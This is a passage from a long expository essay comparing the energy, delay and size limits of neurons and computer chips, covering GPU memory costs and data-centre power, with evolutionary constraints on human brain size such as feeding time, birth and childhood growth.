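A neuron's energy use rises much faster than the amount of information it sends. As in Cannell's estimate for synapses, N open channels can signal only about √N distinct levels, which is ½ log₂ N bits per reading. A hundred channels give about 3.3 bits and ten thousand give 6.6. Using ten thousand channels therefore takes a hundred times the energy to send twice the information, or 50 times as much energy per bit.

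A neuron built to follow rapid changes also uses more energy, even at rest. Its membrane stores charge, and the voltage can change quickly only if many channels are open to let charge on and off. Ions leak through those channels even when the neuron isn't signaling, and pumps must use energy to move them back.

In 1998, Laughlin and two colleagues measured how much energy the blowfly's eye uses to transmit information. A single synapse used about 10,000 molecules of ATP per bit. The light-detecting cells and the neurons they feed, which send faster and more reliable signals, used between one million and ten million. These measurements support Laughlin and Sejnowski's point that using many noisy neurons saves energy.

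Synapses in the mammalian cortex also seem to be energy-efficient. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* modelled cells that receive visual signals in the cortex and found that information per unit of energy peaks at a particular synapse strength. Past that peak, stronger currents carry more information but use disproportionately more energy. If synapses evolved to be near this peak, as their strength suggests, they could carry more information by using more energy per unit of information. That fits the diminishing returns that Laughlin and Balasubramanian expect and is evidence against a fixed maximum.

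### Communication and computation

Whether the brain uses most of its energy on computation or communication depends on how the two are defined. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that computation uses 0.1 watts and communication uses 3.5 watts.

They treat each neuron as making an estimate from its inputs and sending it out as the length of time between two spikes. Computation combines the inputs to produce the estimate. It uses the ATP needed to pump back the ions that excitatory synapses let in during that interval. Communication carries the result elsewhere without changing it, as the optic nerve carries signals from the eye. Its energy uses include firing the spike, maintaining the axon's resting voltage and recycling the packets of glutamate. They also estimate that 27 per cent of the cortex's power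 is used to grow synapses, which is part of the energy needed for learning.

Their own figures have changed considerably. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much. Using a different definition, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had attributed 99.998 per cent of a neuron's energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to one. Howarth and colleagues' energy budget for the rat can support the opposite conclusion. They assign half of all signalling energy to events in the receiving cell, so if all of that counted as computation, computation would use at least as much energy as communication.

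How close neurons seem to be to the physical limit depends on how their computation is defined, so a claim that they compute near that limit means little without the definition. Levy and colleagues found that, under an ordinary description of a neuron's work, its energy use is over a hundred million times the thermodynamic minimum. When they separated communication from computation, they predicted that one aspect of the computation comes close to the best possible.

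The 35-fold ratio is more useful for explaining why neurons have so many synapses. Sending a spike takes a lot of energy, so it is more efficient for a neuron to collect plenty of input first and make each spike informative. Levy and Calvert calculated that a neuron gets the most bits per joule when it receives about 2,000 successful inputs for each spike it sends. They separately estimated the number from anatomy and physiology at about 2,500. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, on the primary visual cortex, uses the ratio to argue that representing a scene takes less energy with a few neurons firing rapidly than with many firing slowly.

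*Beyond scaling* (2026) argues that as a brain gets larger, the energy it spends on communication grows faster than the energy it spends on computation, because white matter grows faster than grey matter. Building a brain from a different material would not automatically avoid this problem, since *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) reports that fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

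### Whether every neuron needs the same amount

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that a brain's energy use was roughly proportional to its number of neurons in six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Average sugar consumption per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across these species, although biologists had long assumed that larger brains have larger neurons that each use more energy. If energy use stays proportional to neuron count, a human brain with twice as many neurons would need about 32 watts.

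Energy use per synapse varies much more between species than energy use per neuron. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* reports that a synapse in the cortex of a human or rhesus monkey may use a fifth or a sixth as much sugar as one in a rat or cat. Primate neurons have more synapses but use a similar amount of energy, so each synapse gets less. Similarly, in Lennie's comparison, a gram of human cortex uses about a third as much sugar as a gram of rat cortex, even though each human spike uses more energy. He infers that far fewer of the neurons in human cortex are active at once.

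The constant energy use per neuron might be the minimum a working neuron needs, but six mammal species are too few to establish that, and evidence from birds suggests otherwise. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues injected pigeons with a radioactive form of sugar, scanned them, and found that an average pigeon neuron uses about a third as much sugar as an average mammalian one. If human neurons needed as little, the brain's present energy supply could support roughly 260 billion of them.

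Pigeon neurons are small, with less membrane for ions to leak through, and birds are warmer than mammals, which makes channels open and close faster and may waste less sodium. Either difference could reduce the energy each neuron uses. But the study covers one species and measures sugar use per neuron, not per spike or per bit. If a pigeon neuron also sends less information to fewer cells, it may be no more efficient than ours. Still, the result shows that neurons can run on less energy than mammalian neurons use, so Herculano-Houzel's constant alone is not enough to conclude that humans are at the neural limit.

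### Ten bits per second

All this activity produces behaviour that carries surprisingly little information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and feats of memory, and estimated that people do all of them at around 10 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a person's information rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome they remove each second. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second. Only actions that change the text count, so pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing. Zheng and Meister joked that typing through a brain implant with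 very many channels might eventually match the rate of a phone call.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in Nature Neuroscience that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second. A person who walks over rough ground or recovers from a stumble adjusts many muscles at once, using a constant stream of signals from the skin, joints and inner ear. People do most of this without noticing, and the survey's tasks don't include it. The objection is right about the brain's total work, but the survey's figure still describes how fast people make deliberate choices.

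The rate of 10 bits per second is a poor measure of the brain's efficiency. Dividing 16 watts by that rate gives 1.6 joules per bit, more than 10²⁰ times Landauer's minimum. The figure is so high because the calculation counts only the information in the chosen action, while nearly all the brain's activity goes into choosing that action and controlling the body.

Information rate is a poor measure of intelligence. A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so each move carries at most about five bits, whether a beginner or a world champion makes it. If both take a minute per move, they have the same information rate. A better brain could therefore make much better choices while still working at 10 bits per second.

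## Energy, delay and size in computer chips

Chips have constraints similar to those on neurons. Their wires use energy, their signals take time to travel, and very small switches are hard to control. But the sizes of these limits are very different, and engineers can replace a part that limits performance, which evolution rarely can. Chips resemble brains most in energy use, since both can use far more energy moving information than processing it.

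### Why fetching a number takes more energy than using it

The arithmetic circuits of a processor hold only a few numbers at a time. The rest are in memory, mostly DRAM, a cheap and dense kind on separate chips. Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, made the energy used by this arrangement well known among engineers. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) summarises his results as showing that fetching data from DRAM takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a calculation on the chip. *Functions to compute energy per operation on a chip*, a short program by V0XNIHILI based on Horowitz's table, lists 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for adding two 8-bit numbers and 3.1 picojoules for multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

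Storing a number also takes little energy. According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), a memory cell needs little more energy to switch than an arithmetic circuit does, and memory uses a lot of energy because data has to be carried to and from the cell. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list about 0.01 picojoules for storing a bit in DRAM and 5 picojoules for accessing it.

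Most of that difference comes from the wires, because longer wires require moving more charge and need extra circuits to strengthen the signal. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites studies in which the energy needed to move a bit grows as distance raised to a power between 1 and 3, so moving it ten times as far takes 10 to 1,000 times the energy.

Smaller parts do not solve this. A smaller transistor, the basic switch of a chip, uses less energy to switch, but a centimetre of wire stored about as much charge in 2022 as in 2007. As transistors shrank and multiplied, wires used a growing share of the energy, and Ho and colleagues think they now use most of it. Similarly, white matter makes up a larger share of larger brains.

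### Picojoules per bit

Some of the best public measurements are for Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. They keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM right beside the processor. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, collected energy figures for the parts of an A100. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured the memory of three H200s and modelled its successor, HBM4. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) gives an industry standard's target for links between chips in the same package.

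| Route | Energy (picojoules per bit) |
|---|---|
| Between chips in one package (target) | 0.25–0.5 |
| On-chip memory beside the A100's arithmetic circuits | 1.6 |
| On-chip memory shared by the whole A100 | 4.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory, H200 (memory only) | 6.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory, HBM4 (memory only, modelled) | 6.2–6.7 |
| Between GPUs (2020 figure) | 8 |
| High-bandwidth memory, A100 (including the route across the processor) | 13.1 |

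The A100 uses 0.7 picojoules for one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers. It uses 210 picojoules, 300 times as much, to fetch a single 16-bit number from high-bandwidth memory.

The figures for memory differ partly because they cover different parts of the data's path. Moving data across the processor takes 8.5 of the A100's 13.1 picojoules, and the memory itself takes 4.6. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules for the type of memory in the H200, half of what Olgun and colleagues found. Olgun and colleagues' figure is the better guide to a working machine because it comes from GPUs reading 4.52 trillion bytes per second, close to their top speed, while the memory drew 248 watts. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found a similar maximum for the H200's memory, about 220 watts, compared with 120 for the H100's.

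According to *RPU*, moving a bit inside a memory stack takes 0.2 picojoules per millimetre, so shorter routes save energy. The paper proposes a smaller stack, with shorter routes, that would need only 1.45 picojoules per bit, but each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much. Olgun and colleagues estimate a much smaller saving from HBM4, the next standard generation, which at full speed would use at most 6 per cent less energy per bit than the memory before it.

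### Many users, one fetch

Language models fetch a lot of data from memory and do very little arithmetic with it. To produce each token, a word or part of a word, a standard model uses all its weights. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* calculates the energy needed to fetch them for a model with 7 billion weights, which take up 14 billion bytes. At 20 picojoules per bit, typical of phone memory, this comes to 2.24 joules per token, enough to run a human brain for a seventh of a second.

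The paper treats this as a minimum that no improvement in arithmetic can lower, which is true for a machine with one user. But a data centre serves many people at once, and a chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to all their requests. On an A100, fetching a 16-bit weight takes 210 picojoules, and the multiplication and addition that use it take 1.4. Fetching therefore takes 99 per cent of the combined energy with one user, 82 per cent with 32, half with 150 and 13 per cent with 1,000. Real chips spend more than this on moving data, because they also move numbers around inside the processor and have to fetch each user's conversation separately.

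Sharing a processor among more users can save more energy than using memory with a lower energy per bit. Karfakis and colleagues compared high-bandwidth memory with GDDR7, which uses 1.4 times as much energy per bit but gave each processor 128 gigabytes instead of 40, enough to serve more users at once. Where users would accept between 6 and 20 tokens per second, the processors with GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule.

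The share of AI's energy spent moving data therefore depends on the machine and how busy it is. The H200's memory alone can use 35 per cent of the GPU's 700-watt limit. *Sangam* (2025) describes a proposed memory chip in which reading the stored numbers would use 1.7 of the 1.9 watts, even though the chip does arithmetic inside the memory.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Levy and Calvert estimated that the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation. By the calculation above, an A100 with one user uses 150 times as much energy to fetch weights as to compute with them, but with 1,000 users it uses less energy for fetching than for computing. The two ratios measure different things, so they don't show whether the chip is better or worse than a brain at either load.

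A synapse stores the strength, or weight, of a connection and applies it on the spot, so a brain doesn't have to fetch its weights. Only the neuron's output has to travel. *Brain Efficiency* puts the saving at about 10,000-fold, because there are about 10,000 connections for every neuron. It estimates that a GPU would use almost 3,000 joules to read the weights of a brain-sized network once, or 300 kilowatts if it did so 100 times per second. That calculation relies on Cannell's disputed model of wires, but using Olgun and colleagues' measurement of real memory instead would more than double the result.

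According to the same essay, holding a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 GPUs of 2021, but those GPUs would have enough computing power to run about 1,000 copies of it at the brain's speed. The copies could then share much of the energy spent on fetching data, whereas a brain's synapses serve only one person.

Chips and brains also differ in precision. A digital chip carries every bit of a number exactly, while a synapse transmits a rough strength and often fails to transmit at all. AI engineers have been moving towards shorter numbers to save energy. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy of fetching a number to a quarter and, by Ho and colleagues' rule, the energy of multiplying to a sixteenth, so data movement makes up a larger share of the remaining energy use.

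### Signals that cross a continent

A signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in a glass fibre travels about 2,000 kilometres, more than the distance from Madrid to Berlin, so a signal between two computers that far apart can take no longer than one between two sides of a brain.

Data centres can't exchange everything their networks have learned as quickly as light can travel between them. Suppose two data centres are training copies of a network with a trillion weights and send each other two bytes for each weight. Over a link that carries 50 billion bytes per second, the transfer takes 40 seconds, 4,000 times as long as the light's 10-millisecond journey. More links would shorten the transfer. The copies could also exchange changes less often, but their weights would then differ more between exchanges.

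Bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second, is a limit inside a single machine too. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a read speed of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read everything once. Cochrane and colleagues calculated that a signal in the brain can reach every memory in about 17 milliseconds. If each of the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses holds one byte, about 2,000 H100s could store as much and search it in parallel in 24 milliseconds. Chips' much faster signals therefore give them no speed advantage on this one task, which suits the brain's layout perfectly. The H100s would also draw 1.4 megawatts, about 90,000 times as much as a brain.

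Bandwidth is hard to increase because the connections to high-bandwidth memory have to fit along the edge of the processor. Doubling a chip's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge, so the arithmetic circuits' need for data grows faster than the bandwidth. Prothero and Sundsten saw a similar problem in the cortex, where all the fibres from a fold have to pass through the opening at its base.

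One way round this is to keep all the weights in memory on the processor itself. Chips from the company Groq do this and read data 24 times as fast as an H100, but each holds only 0.23 gigabytes. Golden and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion weights needs from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the type. In their calculations, Groq's chips are among the best for producing tokens from that model if communication between chips takes no time, but not when the delays are included. Cerebras, another company, avoids much of this communication by making one processor out of an entire silicon wafer. In tests with a small model, this processor took less than a quarter of the H100's time per token.

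Synchronisation adds further delay. Karfakis and colleagues explain that when several GPUs split each layer of a network, they must combine their results twice per layer. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 exchanges for every token. At each exchange, all the GPUs wait for the slowest and use energy while they wait. Golden and colleagues found that GPUs draw about 20 per cent of their rated power when idle, and that the Cerebras wafer draws 80 per cent. Engineers respond by keeping work that needs constant exchange among close neighbours, much as Ringo thought large brains do.

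Sandberg's point that delays matter more in faster machines applies even to a single chip. Light travels only 16 centimetres in a vacuum during one cycle of an H100. According to *Brain Efficiency*, the fastest axons carry a signal about 10 centimetres in the time a neuron needs to fire.

### Fox's forecast about transistors

Fox argued in 2011 that transistors were approaching a limit like the one channel noise sets for axons. Manufacturers add small amounts of elements such as boron to silicon to control how it conducts. Scientific American gave the size of the latest transistors as 22 nanometres and predicted that at about 10 nanometres, one boron atom more or less would make them behave unpredictably. Chance matters more when there are fewer added atoms, as it does with ion channels. The typical error is 10 per cent with 100 atoms but over 30 per cent with 10.

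Chips kept improving because engineers changed the transistor. In the older design, the channel that carries the current lies flat beneath the gate, which switches the current on and off. In a FinFET, which became common in the 2010s, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. This gives the gate such good control of the current that the fin needs few or no added atoms, which removes most of the problem Fox described.

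The same change greatly reduced leakage, the current that slips through a transistor when it is off. In the early 2000s, leakage was forecast to overtake all other uses of energy in chips by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the old type, as many as an H100 has, would lose 520 watts to leakage. With published figures for low-leakage FinFETs, the total is about a hundredth of a watt. Fast chips leak more than that, but far less than they would with the old design.

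Fox's threshold has not had a fair test, however, because names such as "3 nanometres" and "2 nanometres" now only label generations of manufacturing, though they once matched a real dimension of the transistor. Fox's 22 nanometres was also a label of this kind. In a "3-nanometre" process, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nanometres apart, and each gate is more than 10 nanometres long. Averaged over the whole chip, the H100's transistors are about 100 nanometres apart, which is also the width of the thinnest axons.

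Miniaturisation has nevertheless slowed. A 2022 industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues projects that the spacing between gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by that proportion in both dimensions, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area, whereas engineers used to double the number about every two years.

### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary digital chips could become. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They chose a range of values for each quantity. For example, they assumed that an operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and that the average wire is between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long. They drew values at random from these ranges many times.

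The middle estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a typical range of 40 to 1,000 times. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023.

Part of the gain would have to come from lower voltages. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1, roughly the height of a neuron's spike, would cut that energy to a fiftieth. But at lower voltages, heat makes a transistor's on and off states harder to distinguish. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 0.06 volts to change its current tenfold. At 0.036 volts, the theoretical minimum, the on current would be only about four times the off current. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

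Whether chips can become more energy-efficient than the brain depends on how much computation the brain does. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts. According to Coefficient Giving's report, that speed is more likely than not enough to match a brain. If it is, the chip uses 44 times as much power as the brain, and a 200-fold gain in efficiency would make chips almost five times as efficient as the brain. If the brain's synapses perform the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations per second and a machine has to reproduce them all, today's chips would need about 70 kilowatts, and after the same gain they would still be about 20 times less efficient than the brain.

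The estimate excludes several kinds of machine that might do better, including optical and analogue computers, computers that recover the energy of each operation, and chips that compute inside their memory. Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips combine some of these ideas. They keep weights beside the circuits that use them and send a signal only when an artificial neuron fires, so they can run on very little power when there is little activity. They don't have to fetch weights from a separate memory, but they still have to send signals between neurons. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes another unconventional machine, built from bits that flip at random. It estimates that in a version with about 50,000 of these bits, the logic on the six chips would use 1.5 watts and the links between the chips 2 to 4 watts.

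Stacking memory on top of the processor would shorten the wires without such a radical change. A brain can fill three dimensions with working parts because each cubic centimetre gives off only about a hundredth of a watt. Chips run so hot that they have to stay nearly flat, and stacked memory traps the heat. Karfakis and colleagues therefore limited a stacked version of the A100 to 250 watts instead of 400. In their model, the stacked chip had the same arithmetic circuits as the original and still produced tokens 1.85 times as fast, though it trained networks only 1.17 times as fast.

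### From 20 watts to a gigawatt

A machine can also make up for poor efficiency by using more power. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor and enough to power about 47 million human brains at 20 watts each.

The data centre does the work of far fewer than 47 million brains. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that GPUs typically use a little over 60 per cent of a server's energy when it runs a language model. Sixty per cent of the 946 megawatts would power about 800,000 H100s. These would match about 800,000 brains by the lower estimate of the brain's work, and about 8,000 by the higher one. Newer chips would raise both numbers. Even 8,000 brains' worth of computing is far more than a skull could hold, but the bandwidth limits described above make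 it doubtful that so many chips could work together as closely as the parts of one brain.

Chips have cost much more than the electricity to run them. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculated that running it at full power for five years would use $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, 946 megawatts costs about $830 million a year, which the largest technology companies can afford.

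Getting that much power in one place is harder. A new site may wait years for a grid connection, and it needs cooling equipment that can remove nearly a gigawatt of heat. High-bandwidth memory has also been scarce. These shortages limit how fast the industry can build larger machines and can make them more expensive, but more power stations and memory factories would ease them.

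## What stopped human brains from growing larger

A company can build a bigger computer by buying more chips and electricity, but bigger brains required our ancestors to find more food and brought harder births and longer childhoods. If these burdens stopped the human brain from growing, its present size is the one that best balanced them against the benefits for survival and reproduction, and not necessarily the largest that neural tissue allows.

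### Hours in the day for eating

Wild apes spend much of the day feeding on leaves and fruit. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how large a brain such a diet could support. From 11 species of monkeys and apes, they estimated that an animal weighing M kilograms gets 25.35 × M^0.526 calories from each hour of feeding. Its body uses 70 × M^0.75 calories a day at rest, and every billion neurons in its brain use another 6. An animal with N billion neurons therefore has to feed each day for

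hours = (70 × M^0.75 + 6N) / (25.35 × M^0.526)

A person who weighs 60 kilograms and has 86 billion neurons needs about 1,510 calories a day for the body and 516 for the brain. Getting that much food at 218 calories an hour takes 9.3 hours.

As apes get heavier, their bodies' energy needs grow faster than the energy they can take in per hour, so a very large ape has little left for its brain. In the model, an ape that feeds for ten hours a day, the longest that gorillas are known to feed, can have at most 113 billion neurons, at a body weight of 64 kilograms. An ape that feeds for eight hours can have at most 53 billion, at 24 kilograms. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel doubt that apes can sustain much more than eight hours of feeding a day, because they also need time to build nests and interact. Orangutans lose weight when food is scarce, and those in Borneo, where food is poorer, have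 smaller braincases than those in Sumatra.

On an ape's diet, earlier ancestors with 30 to 40 billion neurons would have needed to feed for a little over seven hours a day. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion, would have needed more than eight, and our own species more than nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel propose that *Homo erectus* escaped this limit by cooking. Cooked food is easier to chew and yields more energy. If cooking doubled the calories from each hour of eating, the person in the example would need only 4.6 hours. Those who cooked could spend the time saved on social life and other demanding activities where extra neurons were useful.

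Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated the model's hourly food intakes by dividing each species' resting energy needs by the hours it spends feeding, rather than measuring how much it eats. The model therefore reproduces the feeding times of living apes largely because those times were used to build it. An ape that could eat faster but had no reason to would appear to be at its limit.

The human result also depends on a high estimate of the brain's energy use. The estimate is 516 calories a day, or 25 watts, but the oxygen measurements given earlier imply about 330 calories, or 16 watts. At 16 watts, the person in the example would need to eat for 8.4 hours a day. The same correction gives 8.5 hours for the gorilla, so supporting a human brain on raw food would take no more feeding time than a gorilla already manages.

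Cooking is the most disputed part of the account. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the formula for hourly intake comes from animals that eat mostly plants and leaves out any shift towards meat and fat. National Geographic noted that the 2012 study cannot show whether meat or cooking supplied the energy for larger brains. The dates favour meat, at least for the start of the growth, because *Homo erectus* appeared nearly two million years ago and the oldest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are about a million years old. Either way, richer food would have let our ancestors feed more neurons, with no change in the neurons themselves.

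### Paying for a large brain

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler suggested that our ancestors could fuel larger brains because their guts shrank. Guts, like brains, use a lot of energy for their weight, and humans have small guts for their size. According to this expensive-tissue hypothesis, better food let our ancestors manage with smaller guts, which left more energy for the brain.

The trade-off does not hold for mammals in general. In 2011 Ana Navarrete and her colleagues compared the organs of 100 mammal species and found that those with larger brains for their body size did not have smaller guts or other energy-intensive organs. BioTechniques' *The burden of being brainy* reports that a study of 30 species of elephantfish, some with brains as large for their bodies as ours, also found no strong link between brain size and the size of other organs. Herculano-Houzel thinks the hypothesis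 needs changing because she expects a brain's energy use to depend on its number of neurons, not its size.

Humans seem to have fuelled their larger brains mainly by using more energy in total. Researchers have measured the daily energy use of people and apes by giving them water labelled with rare isotopes and tracking how quickly the isotopes leave the body. After allowing for body size and activity, people use about 400 calories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Even the smallest of these differences would be enough to supply the whole human brain, which uses about 330 calories a day. Organs use much of the extra energy while the body is at rest.

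A larger energy budget needs a larger blood supply. *The aorta in humans and African great apes, and cardiac output* reports that the human aorta, the main artery from the heart, is wider at its root relative to body mass than a chimpanzee's or gorilla's. The aorta also leaves an impression on the spine in humans and Neanderthals but not in great apes. Evolution could therefore raise the energy supply that limits the brains of other apes, but it did so only as far as the extra food was worth the effort and danger of getting it.

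### Birth

A human newborn's brain is 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates, according to *Take it to the limit*, a critique of energy-based explanations of when birth happens. Anthropologists have traditionally explained this difference with the "obstetrical dilemma". Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, but a baby with a large brain needs a wide birth canal. On this account, mothers give birth early, while the baby's head still fits.

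Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) reject this explanation in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*. They point out that human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight. It takes 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees and 37 or 38 in gorillas and orangutans. Human newborns also have brains 47 per cent larger than those of newborn gorillas. Their brains look undeveloped only in comparison with the much larger brains of human adults.

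Dunsworth and colleagues also did not find that a wider pelvis makes walking harder. In tests on 15 men and women, hip width did not predict the leverage that the hip muscles work against. They calculate that a mother would need a pelvis no more than 3 centimetres wider to give birth to a baby whose brain was as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's. Some women already have a pelvis that wide. The extra width needed may be smaller, because the calculation assumes a newborn brain of 640 cubic centimetres, which is 40 per cent of an adult brain of 1,600. For an adult brain of 1,350, the newborn's would be 540, and a spherical brain of that size is only a little over a centimetre wider than a newborn's brain today.

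They argue that the mother's energy supply sets the limit instead. Most people cannot sustain more than 2 to 2.5 times their resting rate of energy use for long. Pregnant women reach twice their resting rate by the sixth month and stay there, while the energy needs of the fetus keep growing exponentially. By nine months, meeting those needs could push the mother past about 2.1 times her resting rate. The child grows more slowly after birth, which keeps her within her limit.

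Timing is a weak point of this explanation. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* reports that mothers' sustained energy use peaks during breastfeeding, so they apparently have some capacity left in pregnancy. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* accepts that human pregnancy is not cut short but argues that the need to fit through the birth canal still influenced its length. Dunsworth and colleagues themselves find it hard to explain why birth is such a tight fit if a wider pelvis would do no harm. They suggest that a wider pelvis might increase the risk of injury or prolapse, or that richer diets have recently made babies larger.

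The width of the birth canal and the supply of energy could easily both limit the size of the fetus. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* treats the first as an absolute limit, but notes that twins and triplets are born earlier and smaller than single babies, well before they reach it. Energy is the likelier reason they are born early and small.

Neither explanation implies a limit on the size of the adult brain. A newborn's brain of 350 to 400 cubic centimetres more than triples in size after birth, and a species could in principle evolve a longer period of growth. Hofman therefore thinks it unlikely that the pelvis or deaths in childbirth limit human brain growth, since selection for larger brains in primates also brings longer development after birth. This longer development shifts the burden of growing a larger brain to childhood.

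### Childhood

*Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined brain scans of people from birth to adulthood to work out how much sugar the brain uses at each age. This use peaks in childhood, at a rate equal to 66 per cent of the body's resting energy use and 43 per cent of all the energy the child needs in a day. In adults, the brain accounts for a fifth of resting energy use. From infancy to puberty, the body grows more slowly when the brain uses more sugar. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that children grow slowly because their brains leave too little energy for faster growth.

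If a child's brain had twice as many neurons and each neuron used as much energy as it does now, the child would need 43 per cent more food or would have to grow even more slowly. Other people would have to provide the extra food for many years. Slower growth would also delay having children and raise the chance of dying before then. This argument is better evidence than the feeding-time model that a larger brain would be a heavy burden, because it rests on measurements of living people, although the link between brain and body growth is only a correlation.

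### Breeding animals for better brains

Breeding experiments can show what would have happened if a species had evolved a larger brain, which fossils and scans cannot. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals learn only moderately well. Better learning may not help them, they may lack the genetic variation needed to improve, or the disadvantages of improvement may outweigh the benefits. If the genetic variation were missing, breeding from the best learners would not improve learning in later generations.

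Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues tried this with the guppies mentioned earlier. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how they started with three stocks of 75 breeding pairs and bred one line for large brains and one for small brains from each. A fish's brain can be weighed only after death, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They compared each brain's weight with the weight expected for a fish of that length. Offspring of the pairs with the largest brains by this measure continued the large-brain line, and offspring of the pairs with the smallest continued the small-brain line.

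After only two generations, guppies bred for large brains had relative brain sizes 9 per cent greater than guppies bred for small brains, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 per cent, and the large-brained fish had 11.9 per cent more neurons. Because the comparison is with fish bred for small brains, the large-brained fish probably differed less than this from ordinary guppies.

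Large-brained females did better at a task that involved telling numbers apart. The psychologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males also learned the way through a maze faster, in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (2014). But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports that brain size made no difference to how 96 females learned when researchers repeatedly switched which choice brought a reward.

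Large-brained guppies had smaller guts, as the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts, and fewer offspring. However, *The quick are the dead*, a study of learning and survival in pheasants, notes that large-brained female guppies survived better among predators. A large brain could therefore raise or lower fitness, depending on the environment. In the formula bI(n) − cn, predators increase b, the number of extra descendants that intelligence brings.

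Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning instead of brain size. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured foods, one made bitter with quinine. Later they offered both foods without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Over the generations the flies became better at learning which flavour to avoid. In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae from these lines competed less well when food was short. *The quick are the dead* adds that flies bred for learning died sooner and that flies bred for long-term memory coped worse with drying out.

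Some of this loss may have little to do with learning. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* reports that flies also became weaker competitors when researchers bred them for fast development or resistance to disease. Breeding strongly for almost any single trait may have this effect. *What are the costs of learning?* found no loss of lifespan, body fat or eggs in parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly. The only sign of a drawback was that the wasps slowly lost their learning advantage once the researchers stopped selecting for it.

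The guppies, flies and wasps had enough ordinary genetic variation to evolve better learning, yet natural selection had not favored it, as the fitness-optimum view predicts. But a guppy's brain is tiny, and nobody thinks it is near the neural limit, so the experiments cannot show whether a much larger brain could still have improved.

### Models of how the brain reached its size

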